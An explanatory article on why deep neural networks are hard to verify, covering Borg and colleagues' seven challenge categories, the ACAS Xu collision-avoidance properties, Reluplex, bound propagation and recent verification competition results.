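# Why deep neural networks are hard to verify: input-space size, robustness, transparency, requirements, tests and attacks

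## What verification means and the seven challenges named in 2018

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. These networks recognise objects in camera images, help doctors read X-rays, control vehicles and generate text. Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a network does what it should. Engineers usually pair it with validation, which means checking whether the stated requirements were the right ones. The literature shortens the pair to V&V.

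Researchers have mathematically verified some conventional software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of a general-purpose operating system, which was checked against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Neural networks are harder to verify this way. A large one may have hundreds of millions of weights, as Borg, Englund and colleagues note in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), and an engineer who reads them will find no line that corresponds to "brake for a pedestrian". Their paper reviews research on verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems, with a focus on cars, and sorts the obstacles into seven categories.

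### A network as a function

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z): it passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. With a₀ = x for the input and L layers in all, the computation is

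aₖ = max(0, Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, L − 1, and f(x) = W_L a_{L−1} + b_L.

The matrices W hold the weights, and the vectors b hold the added constants. Training adjusts both until the outputs fit the training data. In a classifier, f(x) contains one score for each class, and the network assigns x to the class with the highest score.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on (its sum is positive) or off, and the activation pattern is the list of which are on. While the pattern stays fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. A network with n ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, with up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. A network with 100 ReLUs, tiny by current standards, could have up to about 10³⁰.

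### Specification, proof and test

A specification is a precise statement of what the network must do, usually a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the network meets the specification for every input it covers. According to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), this requires, among other things, a model of the system, S, and a property to verify, Φ. Tests, simulation and operating experience instead provide empirical assurance, which is confidence based on a sample of inputs. Russell and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for any method that gives "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints, so evidence short of a proof can count.

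A small example shows how proof and test differ. Suppose that two sensors measure the same quantity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a network with two ReLUs computes how far they disagree:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification is that y ≤ 1.5 for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. This is true because two such numbers never differ by more than 1. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a specification or find an input that breaks it, has to establish this from the weights.

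Bound propagation, the approach that needs the least computation, calculates limits on the network's values layer by layer. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. The limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once. This never happens, since one difference is the negative of the other.

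Branch and bound recovers the lost information by splitting the question into cases and bounding each one. If the ReLU for h₁ is on, then x₁ exceeds x₂, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If it is off, h₁ is zero and y is still at most 1. Both cases satisfy the specification, so one split completes the proof. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU, and the verifier has to check all 10³⁰ patterns from the previous section.

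The tighter specification y ≤ 0.95 is false. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample because it satisfies the input condition but violates the output condition. Random tests might also find a counterexample, but only 0.25 per cent of the possible input pairs violate the limit. A tester who draws 100 pairs at random has about a 78 per cent chance of missing all of them, and after 1,000 draws the chance is still 8 per cent. With two inputs, the tester could instead check a fine grid over the whole square, but this is not feasible for even a small image, which has thousands of inputs.

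A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it settles every question it accepts, given enough time. Bound propagation is sound because the ranges it computes always contain the true ones, but it is not complete, since it could not settle the question about 1.5 on its own. Branch and bound over all ReLUs is complete, at least in exact arithmetic, because each fully split case is linear and a standard solver can decide it. However, it may take too long to be practical.

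### Local robustness

For an image classifier, nobody has a formula for "all pictures that show a stop sign", and so nobody can write the obvious specification. Much of the research therefore concerns a narrower property, local robustness, which requires that every input within a set distance of a given input receive the same classification:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x).

Here x is a known input, such as a test image, and ε is the permitted distance. Under the maximum norm, a frequent choice for the distance ‖·‖, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If c is the class of x, the output condition is f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j. The verifier has to show that the smallest of the margins f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) stays above zero throughout the neighbourhood.

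The neighbourhood is large even when ε is small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or change by one brightness level in either direction, the neighbourhood contains 3³⁰⁷² images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. A proof covers all of these images, including the vast majority that tests could never reach.

The formula only compares the network's answer at x′ with its answer at x, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood satisfies it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness at a stated distance. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and the verifier succeeds on 60 of those, certified accuracy is 60 per cent. The other 30 correctly classified images may have counterexamples,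 or the verifier may have run out of time.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. It is also a counterexample to local robustness if the network classifies the original image correctly and the alteration stays within ε.

### The seven categories

The table lists Borg and colleagues' categories, with the definitions slightly reworded. The last three columns give the number of distinct challenges they found in the literature for each category, its median importance in a survey of practitioners (from 1, not at all important, to 5, extremely important), and how many of the 49 respondents gave no rating or answered "I don't know".

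| Category | What it covers | Challenges in the literature | Median rating | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | The very large size of the input space | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Robustness | Operation with invalid inputs or under stressful environmental conditions | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Systems engineering | Integrating learned and conventional components, or engineering them together | 2 | 4 | 8 |
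| Transparency | Difficulties that stem from the black-box nature of the learned system | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what one expects of the learned behaviour | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Test specification | Designing test cases, for example when output is non-deterministic | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Adversarial attacks | Threats from antagonistic attacks, such as adversarial examples | 1 | 4 | 11 |

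State-space explosion in this sense is the problem of the 3³⁰⁷² images. The review's definition of robustness, from an IEEE glossary of software engineering, is much wider than the formula for local robustness. Participants in the industry workshops behind the review discussed a camera-based detector for animals on the road. They wanted it to work at dusk, in rain and in sun glare, without missing an animal, which risks a collision, or reporting one that is not there, which risks emergency braking and a rear-end crash. Glare changes thousands of pixel values by large amounts, so it lies far outside any small ε. A proof of local robustness therefore covers only a small part of what these engineers wanted. Borg and colleagues report that "robustness" often meant "something you can trust" in the workshops, and they call for a study of what the car industry means by it.

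Systems engineering matters because the network is only one part of the system that drives the car. It forms a closed loop with the vehicle. The steering command changes the car's position, which changes the next camera image, which changes the next command. An error can die out or grow over the following seconds, so a specification for the loop has to cover whole trajectories, for example the car's distance from the centre of the lane over time. The wider system can also compensate for the network's weaknesses. Borg and colleagues favour a "safety cage", a monitor that hands control to conventional software when the input looks unfamiliar.

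Poor transparency affects proof indirectly. A verifier works on the weights, so it can prove a property of a network that no one understands, but the lack of understanding makes it harder to choose which properties to prove. It hinders testing more, because a tester who does not know why the network passed one test has little reason to expect it to pass a similar one.

A shortage of clear requirements affects both methods. Training data give the desired output for only some inputs. Engineers narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, light, weather) in which a system is meant to work, but they still have to define correct behaviour within it. Test specification depends on this definition because every test needs a test oracle, something that determines whether the output is correct. For camera images, the oracle is usually a person who labels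 the picture, which makes each test expensive, and a vague requirement leaves the label open to dispute.

In adversarial attacks, unlike the other categories, an intelligent opponent picks the input. A failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary images hardly affects the measured error rate, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. Random tests are a poor way to measure this risk, which is one reason local robustness has drawn so much attention.

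Engineers have to present the evidence they collect on these points in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) uses the related term "assurance case" and compares it to a case in court, with arguments that link evidence to claims. It traces the idea to European practice in nuclear power and transport. It says that test results go to a board, which decides whether to accept a risk or certify a system. Borg and colleagues found that practitioners did not yet know how to build such an argument for cars with neural networks, and that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, gave them little help.

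### Three meanings of "state-space explosion"

The term "state explosion" is normally used in model checking, a form of formal verification in which a program exhaustively searches all possible executions of a system for behaviour that violates a formal requirement. A state is a complete snapshot of the system, including the value of every variable. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states, and each additional ten-state component multiplies the total by ten. The explosion is in the number of states the system can pass through, and it can occur even in a system with very few inputs.

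Borg and colleagues use "state-space explosion" to mean the size of the input space. In the work they consider closest to their own, the term has yet another sense. That work, *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration* (Clark, Kearns and colleagues, 2014), is a US Air Force Research Laboratory report on a year-long study of the obstacles to certifying safety-critical autonomous systems. The Air Force held three workshops for the study, one each with industry, academia and government agencies. According to Borg and colleagues, the study identified four "enduring problems": state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour and human-machine communication.

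The same four appear in the Department of Defense strategy, whose working group held workshops with the Air Force laboratory's group. In the strategy, the "decision space" of an autonomous system explodes, growing exponentially with the conditions, factors and interactions considered. This space is either non-deterministic, with several possible outcomes for one input, or too complex to search. Counting inputs would miss two other causes given in the strategy. Other actors respond to the system's decisions and provoke new ones, and the system's decisions may depend on its past, so the relevant space includes sequences of situations over time.

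Part of this description does not apply to a network that engineers train once and then freeze, because such a network computes the same function every time. Borg and colleagues mostly consider networks of this type. The remaining problem is size, which can come from the inputs, the internal cases such as activation patterns, or the states of the closed loop. Any of these can be large without the others. A controller that reads only a few numbers may still have more activation patterns than any verifier could enumerate, and a very simple controller can operate in a loop with an enormous number of states.

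The differences in meaning affected the review's counts. Its table lists the Air Force report under robustness, systems engineering and transparency, but not under state-space explosion, the first of the report's four problems. Borg and colleagues do not explain the omission, but it shows that assigning challenges to categories involved judgement and that another team might have reached different counts.

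### The evidence behind the list

Borg and colleagues gathered their literature by following citations, a method called "snowballing". They began with 14 papers found through Google Scholar, then looked at the works those papers cite and the works that cite them, and repeated this until they had 64. (The printed list enters four works twice, so the true number is slightly lower.) In each round, two researchers proposed candidates and two others checked them. The team had meant to sort the challenges under two existing schemes, one of them the five safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain and elsewhere had set out in 2016. Neither scheme fitted the material, so they developed the seven categories from the papers themselves.

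The papers are older than the review's title suggests. Twenty-nine date from 2002 to 2007, when aerospace researchers worked on small neural networks that adapt an aircraft's flight controls in the air. Another 25 date from 2013 to 2016 and deal mainly with cars. Much of the list therefore reflects problems that engineers met before deep learning, and the literature reviewed contains rather little about deep networks themselves. This history supports the review's advice that the car industry should learn from aerospace.

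The counts per category are weak evidence of importance. They add up to 21 challenges, drawn from only eight of the 64 papers. Two papers supply half of the entries. A 2004 NASA report on adaptive networks for aircraft appears under five of the seven categories, and the paper by Seshia and colleagues appears under four. The selection rules also affect the counts. A paper had to deal with autonomous physical systems and with V&V or safety analysis, and the team excluded papers on other engineering topics, including requirements engineering. One would therefore expect a low count for requirements specification. Similarly, research on adversarial examples had been growing for years by 2018, but most of it studied image classifiers on standard data sets, not vehicles or aircraft. The only entry under adversarial attacks comes from Seshia and colleagues.

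Only two of the challenges concerned transparency, yet it drew the most proposed solutions. None of the proposals addressed requirements specification or systems engineering.

Alongside the literature review, the team held six workshops with Swedish industry partners, including the truck maker AB Volvo and Volvo Cars, and ran an online survey from July to August 2017. Forty-nine practitioners answered, 38 of them working mainly in Europe, with 20 in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-five reported a basic awareness of machine learning, 16 could implement it alone or with guidance, eight had no knowledge of it, and none claimed to be an expert. Twenty-nine rated robustness extremely important, which is 59 per cent of the sample, or 69 per cent of the 42 who rated it. Every other category had a median rating of 4, and adversarial attacks seemed slightly less urgent than the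 rest.

The survey also indicates how separate the seven categories are. The team calculated Spearman rank correlations, which measure whether people who rank one item high also rank another high, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The ratings of state-space explosion and transparency correlate at 0.91, and those of requirements and test specification at 0.71. The second correlation makes technical sense because one cannot design a test without knowing what counts as passing it, and earlier research on aligning requirements with testing also supports the link. Borg and colleagues see state-space explosion and transparency as closely connected issues that both come with large networks.

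That reading is plausible, but a correlation of 0.91 is high enough to consider other explanations. Knowledge of machine learning explains little of it. Respondents who knew more rated both categories higher (the correlations are 0.61 for transparency and 0.54 for state-space explosion), but holding knowledge constant with the standard formula still leaves a correlation of about 0.87. A more serious possibility is that many respondents did not distinguish the two terms. State-space explosion had the most missing answers of any category, 12, and transparency had 11, so at most 37 people rated both, and perhaps as few as 26. Borg and colleagues suspect that non-experts find these two challenges hard to grasp. They do not say how they treated missing answers in the calculation, which could matter if the same people skipped both items.

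Chance is unlikely to explain correlations this strong, but it may well explain some of the weak ones. The team counted anything above 0.3 as a weak correlation. With 37 respondents, a coefficient above roughly 0.33 in either direction occurs by chance about one time in twenty, and the survey's 16 items of this kind form 120 pairs.

Sampling limits the survey more than arithmetic does. The team recruited the 49 respondents through its own extended network and advertisements in LinkedIn groups. This is a convenience sample, so nobody knows how the respondents differ from the engineers who never saw the invitation or ignored it. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around the 59 per cent for robustness, but no margin can be calculated for a convenience sample. The survey does show that practitioners outside the project recognised all seven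 problems as real. It cannot establish an order among the six categories with the same median, or show how common these opinions are in the industry. It was also poorly suited to discovering an eighth category, because respondents rated a list they were given, although a free-text question did bring up the uncertainty of sensor data and the gap in knowledge between industry and regulators. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting papers is a major threat to the literature review. They also promise a discussion of the main threats to validity, but the 2018 preprint does not contain one.

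The survey found that researchers had mostly proposed mathematical approaches, while practitioners preferred simulated test cases. The 2019 journal version lists eight proposals for formal methods, seven each for control theory and probabilistic methods, and five for test case design. Of the 49 practitioners, 18 called simulated test cases extremely promising. Practitioners gave formal methods a median rating of 4 out of 5, but leaned towards empirical assurance when asked what would help them.

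### The five challenges of Seshia and colleagues

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, the formal-methods researchers Seshia and colleagues used a different approach to compile their own list. They started from what a mathematical proof requires and asked where systems that use AI do not meet those requirements. Borg and colleagues summarise the five challenges as modelling an uncertain environment, stating formally what the system should do, modelling the components that learn, generating training and test data systematically, and building verification engines that scale.

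Several of the five challenges match the seven categories fairly well. Formal specification corresponds to requirements specification, scalable engines are a response to state-space explosion, and data generation overlaps with test specification. The environment model has no category of its own in the review, although it touches on both robustness and systems engineering. This omission matters particularly for proofs, because a proof about a closed loop holds only for the surroundings that the model describes. If an engineer leaves snow out of the model, the proof does not cover snow, however good the verifier is. Seshia and colleagues, for their part, give no separate heading to transparency or to adversarial attacks, although their paper is the review's only source for the adversarial attacks category. The two lists are best treated as different ways of dividing up the same difficulties.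 The five challenges follow the order of the steps in attempting a proof, while the seven categories also include the concerns of engineers who will mostly have to rely on tests.

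## Proving properties of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a turn to the left or right when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which researchers designed to succeed the system now required on large commercial aircraft. A prototype of ACAS Xu built from neural networks has become a standard test case in formal verification, because each network takes only five numbers as input and engineers can write its required behavior in particular situations as inequalities. Most of the obstacles on Borg and colleagues' list are therefore mild here. The main one left is state-space explosion, because the networks have a very large number of activation patterns.

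### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X worked out the best advice for each encounter in advance by solving a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. For ACAS Xu, they stored the results in a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to replace the table, and later replaced that network with an array of 45 to make each lookup faster. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

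Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to every network: the distance (ρ) and direction (θ) to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two determine which network runs. They are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ), for which the designers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory, of which there are five. Each combination has its own network, which makes 45 in total.

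Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and computes a score for each of the five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs vary continuously, so a network could give a wrong advisory between any two tested points.

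### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications, which they call properties. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second, and angles in radians, measured anticlockwise. In full, property 3 is:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest.

The intruder is about 500 metres away, almost straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, so clear of conflict would be the wrong advisory. The team checked this property on 42 of the networks. It left out the three for which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ is at least 60 seconds, presumably because no alert is needed when vertical separation will last another minute.

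Property 8 concerns only the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds:

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,
then either weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score.

This time the intruder is behind and to the right, on nearly the same course, and well separated in altitude. The network may continue or end the weak left turn, but it should not order any other turn.

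The table summarises all ten properties. The last two columns give the results of Reluplex, the verifier the team built, and its total computing time, excluding runs that timed out.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the highest (worst) score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
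| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Nearby intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
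| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder, on a different network from property 6: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Property 7 covers the whole input range of its network, whereas property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that range. Property 3 also does not show that the advice would help. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. The property rules out one gross error, but engineers would need further properties at greater distances to show that the alert comes early enough.

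### Up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) activation patterns. A computer that checked a trillion patterns per second would need more than 10⁷⁰ years to check them all.

Most of these patterns can never occur, because the network has only five inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most

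C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 50 boundaries. This is far fewer than 2⁵⁰. Within any one region the first layer is linear, so the second layer can again cut it into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Repeating the argument for all six layers gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns. Having few inputs removes some 50 orders of magnitude, but the number that remains is still far too large to enumerate.

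### Why the problem is NP-complete

A clever algorithm might avoid the enumeration on some networks, but probably not on all. Katz and colleagues show that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here that means running the network on the proposed counterexample. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be efficiently translated into it. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

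The proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to find values of 0 or 1 for the variables that make every clause true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the terms of a clause, with 1 − x standing for "not x", a single ReLU can evaluate it:

c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output y is the sum of these results over all n clauses, so y can reach n exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the network meets the specification y ≤ n − 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

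This version assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1, whereas real network inputs vary continuously. Katz and colleagues add a component to exclude intermediate values, but it does not work as printed, because it outputs 0 at x = 0.5, which their condition allows. An easy fix is to add x − max(0, 2x − 1) as a second output and consider only inputs for which it is zero, since between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends.

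NP-completeness describes the hardest cases and does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. A verifier can still do well on ACAS Xu if it rarely has to consider both states of a ReLU.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. For property 3, this is an input that meets the five conditions and for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If Reluplex shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

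The name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", after the standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, the weighted sum z that goes in and the value h that comes out. The weights then give linear equations, and the property gives limits on the inputs and outputs. Only the conditions h = max(0, z) are not linear, and Reluplex leaves them unresolved for as long as it can:

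1. It assigns a value to every variable so that the linear equations hold, even if some values lie outside their limits or some pairs violate h = max(0, z).
2. It brings values back within their limits using ordinary simplex steps, which adjust other variables to keep the equations true. If a value is outside its limits and no other variable has room to compensate, the current case has no solution.
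3. Once all limits hold, it picks a pair that violates h = max(0, z) and changes z or h to fit. This may push other values outside their limits, in which case it returns to step 2.
4. If it has had to repair the same pair several times (five in the experiments), it splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and another with the ReLU off.

The search ends when all conditions hold at once, which yields a counterexample, or when every case has turned out to have no solution.

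Katz and colleagues illustrate Reluplex with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs. The ReLUs take inputs z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, and their outputs h₁ and h₂ add up to y. Reluplex must determine whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All variables start at zero, so y is too small, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h₁ + h₂ true, it also raises h₁ to 0.5. Now h₁ no longer equals max(0, z₁), so it sets z₁ to 0.5. The other two equations then give x = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5. The second ReLU outputs 0 for this input, so every condition holds and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. A method that split on both ReLUs at the start would have created four linear problems.

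On larger networks, Reluplex also keeps recalculating the limits of its variables. If the lower limit of some z rises above zero, its ReLU must be on and needs no split. The team often observed that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was enough to determine the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it traces which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, it can abandon the three later ones immediately.

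### What Reluplex proved and what it refuted

The team tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The best of the five, the optimisation program Gurobi, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

The ten properties were much harder. Reluplex checked 171 combinations of a property and a network, proving 130, refuting 36 and failing to settle five. The completed runs took about 244 hours. Proving property 1 took 2.7 hours per network on average and required about 37,000 splits, far fewer than 10³⁸. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, so most of the 300 ReLUs needed no split along any one chain. Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot strictly guarantee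 soundness.

Computing time depends heavily on the size of the input region. The team also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds when each of its values could change by up to 0.01 (in the network's scaled units) and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could change by up to 0.1. A tenfold increase in the distance made the proof more than 2,000 times slower. This helps explain why property 7, which has the largest input region, timed out.

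Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks, which account for all but one of the 36 violations. Property 2 is the seemingly reasonable requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice when the intruder is slow and far away. Katz and colleagues later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable and the specification wrong, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. The verifier could not have made that judgement, and experts had misjudged what to require even though the system had only five inputs and a complete lookup table to compare it with.

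The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so Reluplex only confirmed it, and the method's distinctive contribution was the 130 proofs.

### Bound propagation, relaxation and splitting

The fastest current verifiers no longer search in the way that Reluplex does. Instead, they combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the output

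y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 2.5. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and simple interval bounds give y ≤ 4. As in the previous section's sensor example, these bounds ignore that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs.

A linear relaxation retains part of that dependence. If a sum z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

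max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. The verifier can now add up the two upper limits as formulas and only then insert numbers:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds could not capture. An upper bound of 3 on y would prove the specification y ≤ 3.2 but not y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier has to split the problem.

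The verifier starts by splitting on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is off, only the second contributes, and y is at most 2. If it is on, it contributes exactly x₁ + x₂, and the relaxation of the second ReLU gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, an upper bound that can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits this case on the second ReLU, and the resulting three cases complete the proof.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output | Upper limit |
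|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Not split | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |

The true maximum is 2, reached for example at the input (1, 0). The proof needed three of the four possible cases. This saving is small, but it becomes enormous in a network with 300 ReLUs if most branches end early.

### The same properties in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks, some of which use far larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for the ten ACAS Xu properties in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers pose properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks and the other six for one network each, making 186 questions, and allow 116 seconds per question.

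Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 questions, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 questions, which appear to be those of property 1, compared with the average of 2.7 hours in 2017. Better hardware explains part of the speedup, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor that performs many bound calculations in parallel.

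One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately omits splitting, so its results indicate how much splitting contributes. It uses only a counterexample search, bound propagation and linear relaxation. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties and left the other 85 unresolved.

Having few inputs also helps here because, on small problems, PyRAT can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. Halving all five ranges produces 32 smaller boxes, with tighter bounds within each box. The same step on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The speed of current tools on ACAS Xu is therefore a poor guide to their performance on networks that take images as input.

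### The closed loop around the networks

All ten properties concern a single evaluation of a single network. In flight, the networks form a closed loop with the aircraft, and each advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. The ten properties do not rule out a series of advisories that alternate between left and right while the intruder comes closer. The proofs also take the five input numbers as given, so they do not show what happens if a sensor reports the intruder in the wrong place. To verify that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids collisions, Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X lookup table, which had identified regions where no collision can occur.

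A closed-loop verifier starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It calculates limits on the network's output over the whole set, then uses the equations of motion to find a new set that contains every state the system could reach by the next step. It repeats this until the end of the period being checked. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. However, each set is slightly too large, and the excess grows because each calculation starts from the previous set. After many steps, the set may include unsafe states that the real system never reaches.

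Researchers test such tools in another annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises the pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has three inputs and 100 ReLUs. It issues a new advisory every second, and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending towards it. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses.

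The tools assumed that the pilot follows one of two fixed rules, so none of them covered all of the pilot's choices. Tools that used the same rule gave the same results. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, the specification holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, it holds only for 19.5. Each result took less than half a second.

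A violation under either rule also violates the original specification, so the specification is false for three of the four starting speeds. Whether it holds for 19.5 feet per second is still unknown. The acceleration that is worst at one step may not be the worst over ten steps, because it also affects what the network advises next.

The networks did not cause all of these failures. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot pulls up with the strongest acceleration the benchmark permits, one third of gravity, the gap is 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two, so no advisory could have satisfied the specification. The benchmark also defines a near mid-air collision as the aircraft being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulation covers only ten seconds, starting 25 seconds before the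 aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so a violation here is not yet a near mid-air collision. As with property 2, one has to examine the specification before drawing conclusions about the network.

Other benchmarks show how quickly the excess can accumulate. Their controllers are all small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and none uses camera images. In one benchmark, a network flies a small quadrotor whose state is 12 numbers. The tool CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches its target altitude and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

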